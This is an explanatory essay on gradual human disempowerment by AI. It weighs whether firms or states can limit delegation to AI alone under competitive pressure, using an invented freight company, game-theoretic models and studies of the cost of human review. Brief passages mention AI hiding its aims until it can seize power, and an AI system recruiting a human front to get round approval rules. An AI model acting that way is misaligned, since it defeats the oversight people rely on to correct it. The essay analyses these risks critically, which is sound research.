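# Competitive pressure as an objection to unilateral measures against gradual disempowerment

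## Gradual disempowerment and the measures proposed against it

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that the loss could become permanent even if no human or machine intended it, and they listed measures that governments, firms and researchers might take against it.

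Many of those remedies involve keeping a job, a decision or a sign-off with a person even though a machine could take it over. A common objection is that anyone who does this alone will lose to rivals who don't, so only rules that bind all competitors can work. The objection is much stronger against some remedies than others, and it is hard to judge without knowing what the remedies are for.

### Why institutions serve people

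Older accounts of AI catastrophe usually center on a single disaster, in which either an AI system hides its own aims until it can seize power or somebody uses a system to cause mass harm. The catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither. They start by asking why economies and governments currently serve ordinary people as well as they do.

Big institutions often serve people badly. *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the thesis, acknowledges the wars and pollution but cites longer lives, greater wealth and a much larger population as signs that these institutions work for people on balance. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions cannot run without people. A manufacturer needs workers and so has to pay them. A government needs wages to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry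 out its orders, so it has a reason to keep those people healthy and reasonably content. They can also refuse to cooperate. For example, soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd restrain even a ruler who has abolished elections.

This second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it, but AI may end it. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every task, including new ones, workers will have no other tasks to move to. The state can then fund itself from the profits of AI companies and use machines as police. Jan Kulveit, interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, compared such a state to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they do not depend on most of their citizens for revenue.

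Some people who accept the thesis doubt the link between taxation and representation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi thinks representation depends less on taxation than on people's power to strike, rebel or stop turning up. If that is right, continuing to tax wages would do little to protect citizens once the state could do without their work.

The economy, the state and culture also affect each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. So the obvious defence, using the state to protect people's place in the economy, becomes harder as the need for it grows.

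Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI succeed. A trading firm beats its rivals, a candidate wins an election, and competitors copy them. Problems appear only later, when a company board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy, or an official discovers that nobody in the department understands a public service well enough to change it.

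People can lose influence even when they keep the final vote. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND think tank, calls one way this happens "agenda control". The AI selects the options, and people choose among them without learning what it left out. Boudreaux argues that each step may be sensible even as thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

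How bad gradual disempowerment would be depends on whether it is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems, even if people become richer. This could happen if human incomes doubled while the automated part of the economy grew a hundredfold. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need, for instance because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. The worry is that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment, since people with a tiny share of influence would have little means of defending their living standards.

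Relative disempowerment can be serious without that further step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over where civilisation is going. The paper does not count more automation as disempowerment in itself, and it treats the loss as existential only when people have no realistic means left of reversing it.

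Whether any of this will happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence, and calls the forecasts rather unlikely. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen, as thezvi reads him, argues that people will own the AI systems and therefore control them. thezvi replies that owners will choose to let their systems run without supervision, because those who do so will beat those who don't. This reply relies on the same competitive pressure that drives the scenario and is also said to defeat attempts to stop it.

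### Delegation and an invented freight company

The concern reached the general press in 2026. CBS News explained it with an imaginary hammer maker that must replace its staff with robots once a competitor does. In late November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that the heads of AI companies were quarrelling over whether people should willingly step aside. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* in The Straits Times, Alexandr Wang of Meta had already rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it absurd to attribute such a wish to him. Days later, Marshall (2026) warned in TIME, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across society could soon pass to machines.

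That dispute conflates two questions, which Castro (2026) separates in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The first is whether machines should govern people, and the second is whether people should let machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions that people handle now. Almost everyone in the dispute answers no to the first question. The thesis of gradual disempowerment is that machines can still come to govern people if people hand over enough of this work and these decisions.

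Delegation, in this sense, means giving an AI system work or decisions that a person would otherwise do, make or approve. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. How much decision-making Anthropic delegated along with that work depends on who approves the code.

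Larkfield Freight, an invented company, has 300 lorries and thin profits. It carries goods for supermarkets and factories, and hires smaller hauliers when it runs short of lorries. An AI system already drafts its price quotes, compares its suppliers and ranks job applicants, and people approve the results. The software vendor now offers a version that needs no approval. It would quote prices and sign contracts at any hour, switch hauliers and fuel suppliers, and hire drivers and office staff.

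The offer would give customers quotes in seconds and save Larkfield several salaries, and nothing in it looks like a surrender of human control. But the clerk who approves prices also turns down an occasional job that a driver could finish only by skipping rest, and the buyer sometimes keeps using a local garage through a bad year. If the board accepts, the system will make those decisions according to its instructions. If every haulier accepts, the people who depend on the trade for a living will have to deal with software about their pay and contracts.

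The board could instead adopt a limit on delegation, a rule or practice that keeps some work, decision or approval with people even though AI could take it over. Larkfield would be taking a unilateral measure if it kept human approval of hiring whether or not other hauliers did. Binding coordination puts the same limit on all relevant rivals and penalises those who break it. A law with fines that covers every haulier in the market is an example, but a trade association pledge with no penalty is not.

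Whether a measure is unilateral depends on who the rivals are. A national law on hiring is binding coordination among one country's hauliers, but it is also a unilateral measure by that state if the neighbouring countries have no such law. An argument against acting alone can therefore come up twice against the same rule, once about firms and once about states.

### Four families of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four families. The first is measuring human influence, using indicators of how much people and AI systems each shape the economy, culture and politics, together with agreed warning signs. Boudreaux's suggestions in Homeland Security Newswire show how a firm could do this. It could track how often people override the AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. At Larkfield, these figures might show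 that the clerk still approves every quote but now spends four seconds on each and has not rejected one since spring.

The second family of measures, preventing excessive AI influence, is the one that consists of limits in the ordinary sense. It includes laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in certain fields, and bar AI systems from owning assets or taking part in some markets. It also includes a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds distributed to people, and social norms against AI that is unaccountable or too autonomous. Some of these measures don't require legislation. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued to CBS News for "strategic friction", meaning fixed points where a process can't continue until a person engages. The developer of a system or the company using it could build these in.

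The third family tries to make people stronger where the second tries to hold AI back. Its proposals are a mixed bag:

- faster, more representative and more robust democratic procedures
- a requirement that people be able to understand AI systems or their output in fields such as law and science
- AI delegates, meaning systems that represent a person's interests faithfully and can keep pace with other AI systems
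- institutions that go on serving people after they have stopped needing them
- tools for forecasting and for collective bargaining, so that people see trouble coming and can act together.

An AI delegate for a Larkfield driver might negotiate shifts with the company's scheduling system as fast as the system operates. This is also delegation to an AI, but the AI acts for the driver, who would otherwise have no say.

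System-wide alignment, the last family of measures, is a research programme, and no one yet knows what a solution would look like. Alignment usually means making a single AI system do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues think this is not enough, because a society can drift away from what people want even if each of its AI systems is aligned in this sense. They call for work on "ecosystem alignment", the study of how human values could continue to guide a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and machines.

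The people who would have to act on these proposals are often not the people who would pay for them.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Who would pay first |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of human and AI influence | Statistics offices, AI developers, firms using AI | Taxpayers, and firms that must report |
| Human approval of critical decisions | Lawmakers and regulators, or one firm by choice | The firm, in wages and delay, then its customers |
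| Restrictions on AI ownership and trading | Lawmakers, courts, banks and exchanges | Owners of AI systems |
| Tax on AI revenue | Tax authorities | Firms earning the revenue, and their customers if prices rise |
| Norms against overly autonomous AI | Customers, professions, employers | Whoever follows the norm |
| Better democratic procedures | Parliaments and election authorities | Taxpayers |
| AI that people can understand | Developers and regulators | Developers and users, in lost performance |
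| AI delegates | Developers, perhaps with public money | Users or taxpayers |
| Research on ecosystem alignment | Universities, AI companies, funders | Funders |

Competition matters most when a measure burdens one party but not its rivals. Larkfield, a haulier with an approval step, can lose a supermarket contract to a haulier without one, and a country that taxes AI revenue may see that revenue move to another country. A statistics office that collects new data doesn't lose customers to offices that don't collect it.

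### What limits can achieve

Kulveit and colleagues concede that the second family of measures, limits on AI influence, will often sacrifice something of value. At Larkfield, that is a job lost to a rival at two in the morning because nobody was awake to approve the quote. The more a limit sacrifices, the stronger the motive to evade it. A haulier legally required to have a human approve decisions can employ one clerk to click through hundreds a day. In a critique, thezvi adds a harder case, in which an AI system recruits a person to act as its front, and also asks what oversight is worth when the overseers cannot follow the decision and expect to lose their jobs if they slow things down.

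Limits also work poorly unless they are widely adopted, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. They do not claim that the other families of measures would be enough, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

This concession is large, but narrower than it may seem. Evasion is at least as much a problem for binding rules as for voluntary ones, since a firm has less reason to cheat on a limit it chose itself. A limit that works poorly for society can still do some good locally. Larkfield's drivers, for example, keep a human manager who can hear them out, whatever happens at other hauliers. A stopgap is also worth having if somebody uses the time to find something better. The objection from competition goes further. If it is right, a lone adopter like Larkfield can't have even the stopgap, because rivals will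 either drive it out of business or force it to drop the limit.

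## The argument that holding back alone must fail

People usually put the objection from competition in a single sentence, but it needs five premises to reach its conclusion:

1. A limit on delegation costs performance, because whoever keeps people in a process works more slowly, more expensively or less accurately than it could.
2. The adopter bears this cost and its rivals do not.
3. The rivals turn their advantage into market share, capital or power.
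4. The adopter then drops the limit, or keeps it and becomes marginal.
5. Only a rule that binds all relevant rivals removes the disadvantage.

The first premise is about the oversight cost, which is the money, time and performance that anyone who limits delegation gives up. Suppose Larkfield Freight makes £800,000 a year in profit, and its approval desk costs it £300,000 a year in wages and missed night-time jobs. A rival of the same size that lets the software sign contracts makes £1.1 million. The rival can spend the difference on a few extra lorries each year, or quote slightly less for the next supermarket contract. After some years, Larkfield's board either closes the desk or runs a smaller company.

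*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. Such teams could win on efficiency even if their work no longer reflected the values that people would have brought to it without AI. Larkfield's clerk would then first lose business to another clerk who approves whatever an AI assistant suggests, rather than to a company run by machines.

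Each premise could be false. The first fails wherever a human check catches enough expensive mistakes to pay for itself, and the second fails if somebody else will pay for the check. The third relies on selection, the process by which better-performing firms or states grow while others shrink, disappear or copy them. Selection certainly happens, but the argument needs it to be strong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the thesis, argues that discussions of it are too abstract to show how strong selection is. The essay calls for weighing the pressure to compete against the obvious interest of people in charge in staying there.

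The first four premises don't justify the word "only" in the fifth. They show that a lone adopter needs outside help or money to spare, but not that the help has to be a law. A law that made every haulier keep an approval desk would remove Larkfield's disadvantage, but so would a supermarket that paid Larkfield an extra £300,000 a year for contracts approved by a person, and the supermarket's payment would bind nobody. A national law may not even be enough, since it can cause leakage, in which activity moves from places or firms under a rule to those outside it, such as foreign hauliers without approval desks.

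### Bankruptcy, surrender and irrelevance

Someone who says that holding back alone fails may mean that the adopter goes out of business, that it gives up the limit, or that it survives and keeps the limit but protects too little human influence to matter. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that Larkfield will go bankrupt needs the most proof. Larkfield's desk costs less than its remaining profit, so Larkfield can keep paying for it unless competition pushes prices down. If freight prices fall until the rival only just covers its costs, Larkfield loses £300,000 a year and eventually closes. If they fall by half that much, Larkfield still makes a profit, though less than it might have.

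Giving up takes much less. A board can close the desk in a good year because a consultant forecasts a bad one, or because the shareholders have seen the rival's accounts. Anthropic is a real example, though its case concerns building AI rather than delegating to it. Its original safety policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. The new policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that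 if one developer paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This is a clear case of a company dropping a unilateral measure and citing its competitors. It is weaker evidence that competition forced the decision, since a company that wanted to drop the measure anyway would give the same explanation. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the competitive explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless. If rivals conclude the same, they have less reason to make such promises themselves.

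An adopter can also give up by changing its mind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches a future in which the people most worried about AI start fewer AI companies because they dislike the business. Those who do join in want to feel they are acting sensibly, so their opinions shift to fit what they are doing. A board that went through this would come to think its approval desk had been a bit silly, so it would not see closing the desk as a defeat.

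Even if Larkfield keeps its desk for twenty years and prospers, the desk would still be largely irrelevant to the wider market. People there would be approving contracts for 300 lorries out of perhaps 100,000, and software would be setting the terms for the rest. This isn't strictly a result of competition, because it would be true even if the desk cost nothing. Competition would make the problem worse if Larkfield shrank, but could make it better if other hauliers noticed that the desk works and copied it.

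The useful remedy depends on which failure is likely. A patient owner can keep Larkfield out of bankruptcy, but the next owner may close the desk. A ten-year agreement with the drivers' union would make the desk harder to close, but it would make bankruptcy more likely if the desk became more expensive, and neither measure would make Larkfield larger.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how holding back can fail even if no firm goes bankrupt. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces spending on what every firm in its sector sells. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the loss in sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

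In the model, a fixed number of identical firms each choose, once and at the same time, what share of their tasks to automate. All the firms know exactly how automation will affect sales.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| L | Tasks in each firm, with one worker per task at the start | Any |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do a task | 0.3 |
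| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| αᵢ | Share of its tasks that firm i automates | The firm chooses |
| ᾱ | Average of these shares across all firms | Follows from the choices |
| k | How quickly further tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
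| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending that the sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| Π₀ | A firm's profit if nobody automates | Any |

Firm i's profit, πᵢ, is then

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²).

The terms in the bracket are the wages saved, the sales lost, and the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work. This cost rises with the square of the automated share because a firm automates the easiest tasks first.

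The seven firms sell equal amounts at one price, so they split the sector's sales equally. When one firm automates another task, customers spend 0.35 less, but the firm loses only a seventh of that, or 0.05. It keeps automating until the net saving on the next task, 0.7 − 0.05, equals the cost of fitting that task in, which is kαᵢ. With k = 1, it stops at 65% of tasks. Someone who owned all seven firms would lose the full 0.35 and stop at 35%.

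The formula also shows what happens to a firm if it is the only one to cut automation to 35%. The table gives the change in one firm's profit, as a share of its initial wage bill, compared with the outcome in which all seven firms automate 65%.

| | Six rivals automate 65% | Six rivals automate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 65% | 0 | +9.0% |
| The firm automates 35% | −4.5% | +4.5% |

The firm that cuts back alone gives up savings worth 21% of its wage bill. It avoids 15% in integration costs and recovers 1.5% in sales, so it loses 4.5% overall. Spending by the workers it kept also adds 1.5% in sales at each of its six rivals, or 9% in total. Total profits in the sector therefore rise, even though the firm that cut back loses money.

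This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. The firm gains 4.5% by automating more, whichever column its rivals choose. Even if it believes their promise to hold back, it still does best at 65% automation. The dilemma is starkest when automation has no integration costs and saves less than it destroys in sales. If AI cost 0.8 per task and k were zero, every firm would automate everything and end up worse off, by 15% of its wage bill, than if none had automated.

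In the basic model, the number of firms is fixed, so none is driven out. A firm that holds back sells as much as the others at the same price, but it earns less than it could, and a board that wants the higher profit will stop holding back. This supports the claim that adopters give up, and it doesn't depend on the third premise, that rivals turn their advantage into growth. That premise enters only in an extension where AI also produces more than the worker it replaces. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then takes sales from them. These gains cancel out once every firm has done the same, but the temptation pushes them all further from the rate of automation that would suit them best as a group.

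By the same formula, a firm that cuts back by x from its preferred 65% loses ½kx², which is very little when x is small. A cut of five percentage points costs it about 0.1% of its wage bill, against 4.5% for a cut of thirty, because the last few tasks that a firm automates barely pay for themselves. The model gives good reason to think that lone firms won't hold back far enough, but no reason to think that even slight restraint would ruin them.

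#### Partial agreements and a tax

Suppose four of the seven firms agree to act as one. They choose 50%, since they now count the sales they take from each other but not those they take from the other three. Each member gains 1.1% of its wage bill from the agreement, while each firm outside gains 3.0%, so every member would rather another firm had joined in its place. A member that quietly returned to 65% while the other three kept to the agreement would gain a further 1.1%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals cannot easily see how much a firm has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse, so punishment tends to come too late.

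The proposed solution is a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm that it does to the other firms. In the example, the tax is 0.30 and lowers every firm's automation rate to 35%. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would do this, because neither changes which automation rate earns a firm the most. Whether the firms gain from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. If the state returns it to them in equal lump sums, they get the full benefit of restraint. If the state keeps it, the formula leaves each firm worse off than in the untaxed race, by 6% of its wage bill. This is one reason to expect firms to oppose the tax even though the race harms them. Collecting the tax and stopping automation from moving abroad would also be difficult.

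The size of the problem depends heavily on η, the share of lost wages that is replaced. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses. But they accept that if workers find new jobs fast enough, the effect may be too small to detect.

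#### Layoffs and authority

For gradual disempowerment, the bigger gap in the model is that it leaves out authority. It treats each automated task as one laid-off worker and the harm as lost spending. A firm that keeps all its drivers and pays them well, but lets software decide whom to hire, where the drivers go and when they rest, causes no harm in the model. Yet it has given up much more human control than a firm that lays off half its staff and leaves every important decision to the people who remain.

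Layoffs and delegated decisions also harm different people. Layoffs reduce firms' sales, so even owners who care nothing for workers would prefer less automation overall. Delegating decisions needn't hurt owners at all. If every haulier hands hiring to software, drivers lose the manager who could hear them out, but the hauliers may well earn more. In that case the hauliers would share no loss that gave them a reason to agree on limits, even if inspectors could enforce them. For firms to want an agreement, the people who lose influence would need a way to make that loss matter to the firms, such as a strike or a vote.

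### Races in which each would stop if the other did

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race with a different structure, in which two firms develop a dangerous technology. Each firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's. As long as even one firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

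When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if it is confident that its rival will too, which makes the race an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh open with remarks at Davos in January 2026 that fit this description. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

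If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, and no treaty is needed. At some level of technology, a firm would stop even if its rival stood still forever, because the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. A firm can stop unilaterally at that level, knowing that its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

The result changes when a rival takes time to learn of a stop. In the main example, disaster strikes after one period of continued racing on average. In units of a firm's current profit per period, a world in which both firms have stopped is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.2, and stopping alone with a rival that never follows is worth about 0.7. The safe outcome is so much better that even a slim chance of the rival noticing in time makes stopping worthwhile. Endless racing can sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than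 15 periods on average to arrive, and even then the firms might manage to stop together.

Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop does more damage than delay does. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. If a firm is almost certain that its rival is this type, it races too, and disaster follows. If the firms trust each other more, they could either stop together or race forever. If they trust each other more still, stopping first is worth the risk.

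Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, so a half-good inspection system could be worse than a poor one. Suppose each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being the kind that would stop. If a firm needs more than about 2.3 periods to learn whether its rival has stopped, the two can stop together at an agreed moment, because waiting to check would be too dangerous. If the delay is somewhat shorter, waiting to check becomes attractive, so both wait, and every possible outcome is a race to disaster. Once the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes the better choice, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

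The exact numbers matter little. An 8% chance is enough here only because the disaster in the example is so near and so complete. The important difference from the layoff model is how a firm responds to its rivals. In that model, rivals' restraint gives a firm no reason to hold back, so better information and goodwill achieve nothing, whereas in an assurance game they can be enough to get firms to hold back.

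It isn't obvious which model is closer to gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that leaders can cooperate, because there are few leading states and AI companies, governments can regulate companies, and AI itself may help the parties negotiate. According to the essay, these leaders probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last because each can punish the other's last move. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject that hope for the firms in their model because automation is hard to observe and undo, and because cheating gets harder to detect as the number of firms grows.

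Both could be right about the cases they have in mind. A handful of AI companies that watch each other closely might sustain restraint where thousands of hauliers could not. But the essay is optimistic that leaders would not let themselves be disempowered. It considers a different outcome much more plausible, in which competition disempowers most people while a few owners and officials keep their power. Those leaders would have little reason to cooperate on preventing this, even though they would be well able to.

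### Rivals who do not mind the result

Agreement works only in races that all the parties regret. Two governments may each want a smaller arsenal but build a larger one because the other does. Similarly, the seven firms in the layoff model would all earn more at 35%. In such races, each party can offer to hold back if the others do, but it has to make that offer credible.

Some rivals accept the result that others dread. A haulier that started last year with no office staff has no clerks to protect. An owner may want the largest fleet in the country for its own sake. A government may care a great deal about its power over other states and very little about the power of its own citizens. A mutual limit gives these rivals nothing in return for what they would lose. Setting an example is useless too, since they will take the business that a more scrupulous rival turns down.

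The mere possibility of such rivals also does harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they are the firms that never stop, two firms that would both gladly stop can race to disaster because neither is sure enough that the other will stop.

The remaining options are to pay such rivals or to constrain them. Payment can work if the rival wants money more than growth. Constraint means stopping rivals from arising, or from growing large enough to set the terms for everybody else, which is much more alarming than an agreement. Somebody has to judge in advance whose growth is dangerous and be strong enough to prevent it. An authority with that much power could suppress useful experiments along with harmful ones. It might also leave ordinary people with no more influence than competition would have left them. People who call for "coordination" often don't say whether they mean a binding rule reached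 by agreement or one imposed by constraint.

### How a limit can survive

To survive the objection, a limit has to defeat only one of its premises.

The simplest case is a limit with no net cost. If Larkfield's clerk prevents one disastrous contract a year, the desk may save more than the £300,000 it costs, and a rival without one is making a mistake. Competition then favours the limit. But once the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, the desk becomes a net cost, and Larkfield has to decide whether it has any other reason to keep it. Small limits last longer than large ones, as the layoff model suggests, because giving up the least profitable delegation sacrifices very little profit.

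A limit that does cost something can survive if the adopter recoups the cost. Customers might pay more for it, an insurer might charge less, drivers might accept lower wages to work for a human manager, or the state might subsidise it. The payer needs a way to tell a real approval desk from a clerk who approves everything without checking. The payer may also have competitors. A supermarket that pays Larkfield extra competes with supermarkets that don't, so the same objection can apply to the supermarket.

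Some adopters can bear the cost because they face little competitive selection. A family firm with no debts can accept a lower profit for decades, and so can a monopoly. But protection from competition doesn't give a firm a reason to hold back. In the layoff model, a single firm that had the whole market would stop at 35% on its own, but only because all the lost sales would be its own. Letting software decide whom to hire would lose it no sales, so that reason for restraint would not apply. Firms protected from competition also have no need to worry about customers' disapproval.

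Finally, all the relevant rivals can bear the cost together, under a rule that somebody can check. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists difficulty of enforcement among the conditions that keep a race going, and some limits are harder to check than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival firm could never see. Those records would show how many people a haulier employs to approve its contracts, but to find out whether these people decide anything, an inspector would need the kind of figures that Boudreaux wants firms to collect.

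## What it costs to keep people in charge of decisions

The objection's first premise, that limiting delegation reduces performance, is easiest to test one cost at a time. Larkfield Freight's approval desk costs £300,000 a year. Suppose £200,000 of that is wages and £100,000 is profit lost to delay.

Two more costs don't appear in Larkfield's accounts. Clerks sometimes overrule the software when it is right, so Larkfield turns down a good job or takes a bad one. Larkfield also doesn't bid for some jobs because it has too few people to check the bids. Either loss could exceed the wage bill, and both tend to grow as AI gets better and cheaper.

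### A four-pound check on a fourpenny quote

Suppose the desk checks 50,000 quotes a year. Its wages then come to £4 a quote, whatever the software costs.

| Software, per quote | Software plus check, per quote | Share of the total due to the check |
|---|---|---|
| £4.00 | £8.00 | 50% |
| £0.40 | £4.40 | 91% |
| £0.04 | £4.04 | 99% |

A rival that skips the check saves the same £4 in every row, on jobs worth several hundred pounds each. The last row, where the rival produces quotes a hundred times more cheaply than Larkfield, therefore makes its advantage look larger than it is. If Larkfield's turnover is £40 million, the whole £300,000 is less than 1% of turnover, but more than a quarter of the profit Larkfield would make without the desk. The board will notice that, whether or not it is enough to drive a firm out of business.

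Cheaper software does raise the cost of oversight in pounds, because Larkfield loses the profit on bids that would be worth making only if nobody had to check them. Suppose an online exchange lists two million loads a year. If customers accept one bid in a hundred, and Larkfield makes £20 on each by passing the load to a smaller haulier, bidding for every load brings in £400,000. If the software costs 40p a bid, Larkfield loses money. At 4p, it makes £320,000, but only if nobody checks the bids, since checking them all would cost £8 million. Checking only the 20,000 bids that customers accept would cost £80,000, but this works only if Larkfield's terms let it withdraw after a bid is accepted. The cost of keeping a person in charge therefore depends a lot on whether they check bids before or after customers accept them.

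### The price of review in office work

Few studies have measured the cost of review. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), provides the most useful measurements. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into test tasks, and other professionals compared unlabeled results from AI models and human experts. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, which cost $361 at median wages. Assessing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

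GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, did each task for about 76 cents, 474 times less than the expert. But graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of trying the model once, reviewing the result, and doing the task by hand if the result wasn't good enough:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the cost of the model, R the cost of review, w the share of attempts that are good enough, and H the cost of doing the task by hand. For GPT-5 this comes to about $307, so the saving falls from a factor of 474 to a factor of 1.18. If the expert keeps asking the model for another attempt until one is good enough, the factor is 1.63, and nearly all of the remaining cost is review. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the model once cost more than doing the task by hand.

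By the same formula, even if the model were free and always right, having an expert check everything would still cost $86 a task, about a quarter of what the work used to cost, so AI could make the work at most 4.2 times cheaper. This is a much heavier burden than Larkfield's, because a haulier mostly sells transport and approving the price is a small part of the job, while a firm that sells reports or legal advice has to check the product itself.

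These figures probably overstate the extra cost of oversight. In the formula, an expert redoes every piece of work that failed to beat a human's, but other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, a task would cost about $150 and the saving would be a factor of 2.4. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time supervisors spend checking human work, which firms already pay for. On the other hand, the tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers withheld some of the context, as managers might in practice.

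### When a person makes the decision worse

Human review can also reduce accuracy. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them improved performance where people were better than the AI and lowered it where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them tested much weaker systems than today's. If the pattern holds, adding a person will lower performance on more tasks as AI improves.

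A recent experiment suggests two reasons why people may make poor use of AI help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, in large part because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, stress the opposite mistake, in which people follow AI advice even when their own judgement would have served them better. The same person can make both mistakes. For example, a clerk who plans routes with software may overrule it on the routes she thinks she knows and accept the rest without checking them.

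People can make worse decisions when the AI helping them is better. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those who had low-quality AI or none.

### Paying people to stay alert

Careless recruiters may just be responding sensibly to how they are paid. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans weighed an AI's better choices against the need to keep people motivated to learn. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school considered an employer who can't see how carefully somebody checks an AI's work and can reward only the accuracy of the result. The more reliable the AI, the more this employer has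 to pay for careful checking, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a clerk at Larkfield would want at least £1 to make up for the tedium of checking a quote carefully, that a careful check catches every mistake, and that Larkfield pays the clerk a bonus for each correct quote. If the software gets one quote in 20 wrong, a clerk who approves everything without looking loses one bonus in 20, so the bonus has to be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. If the software gets one in 1,000 wrong, the bonus has to be at least £1,000 per quote, which is more than many of the jobs bring in.

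Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version. When pay is linear in accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on how much care the employer wants. Under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a more elaborate bonus doesn't solve the problem. The payment may grow much more slowly, though, because the minimum they prove for these rules rises only with the logarithm of 1/p.

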